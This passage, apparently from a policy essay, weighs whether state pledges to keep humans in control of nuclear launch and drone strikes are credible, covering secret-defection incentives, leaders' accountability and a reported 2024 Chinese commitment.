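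These positions are consistent because a state gains more from breaking one pledge than the other. A state that secretly lets a machine launch its nuclear weapons risks an accident without deterring anyone, since its enemies don't know. A state that secretly stops requiring human approval for drone strikes might win a battle. An honest rival therefore loses little by keeping the nuclear pledge but could lose a great deal by keeping the drone pledge. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong against an unverified promise to have humans approve every drone strike, but weak against a promise to keep machines away from nuclear launch.

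In the version of the delegation game where restraint could last, a government had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back, so a pledge that raised its estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would make restraint its best choice. A pledge can do that only if breaking it would hurt the leader who made it. An American president who broke one would risk leaks, hearings and resignations, while a Chinese leader would risk much less. Dodge and Hochberg treat this difference as a handicap for the United States, but it also makes American promises more believable, which helps if the United States wants its rival to feel safe enough not to automate.

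Advance talks may also change what a rival is willing to promise. In 2021 the Commission reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks hesitated to say that China would commit to human control of nuclear launch. In 2024 Xi made that commitment publicly. Nobody outside China knows whether it changed the country's command system. Compliance with rules of conduct at sea is easier to check, because a ship's crew can see when an unmanned boat comes too close.
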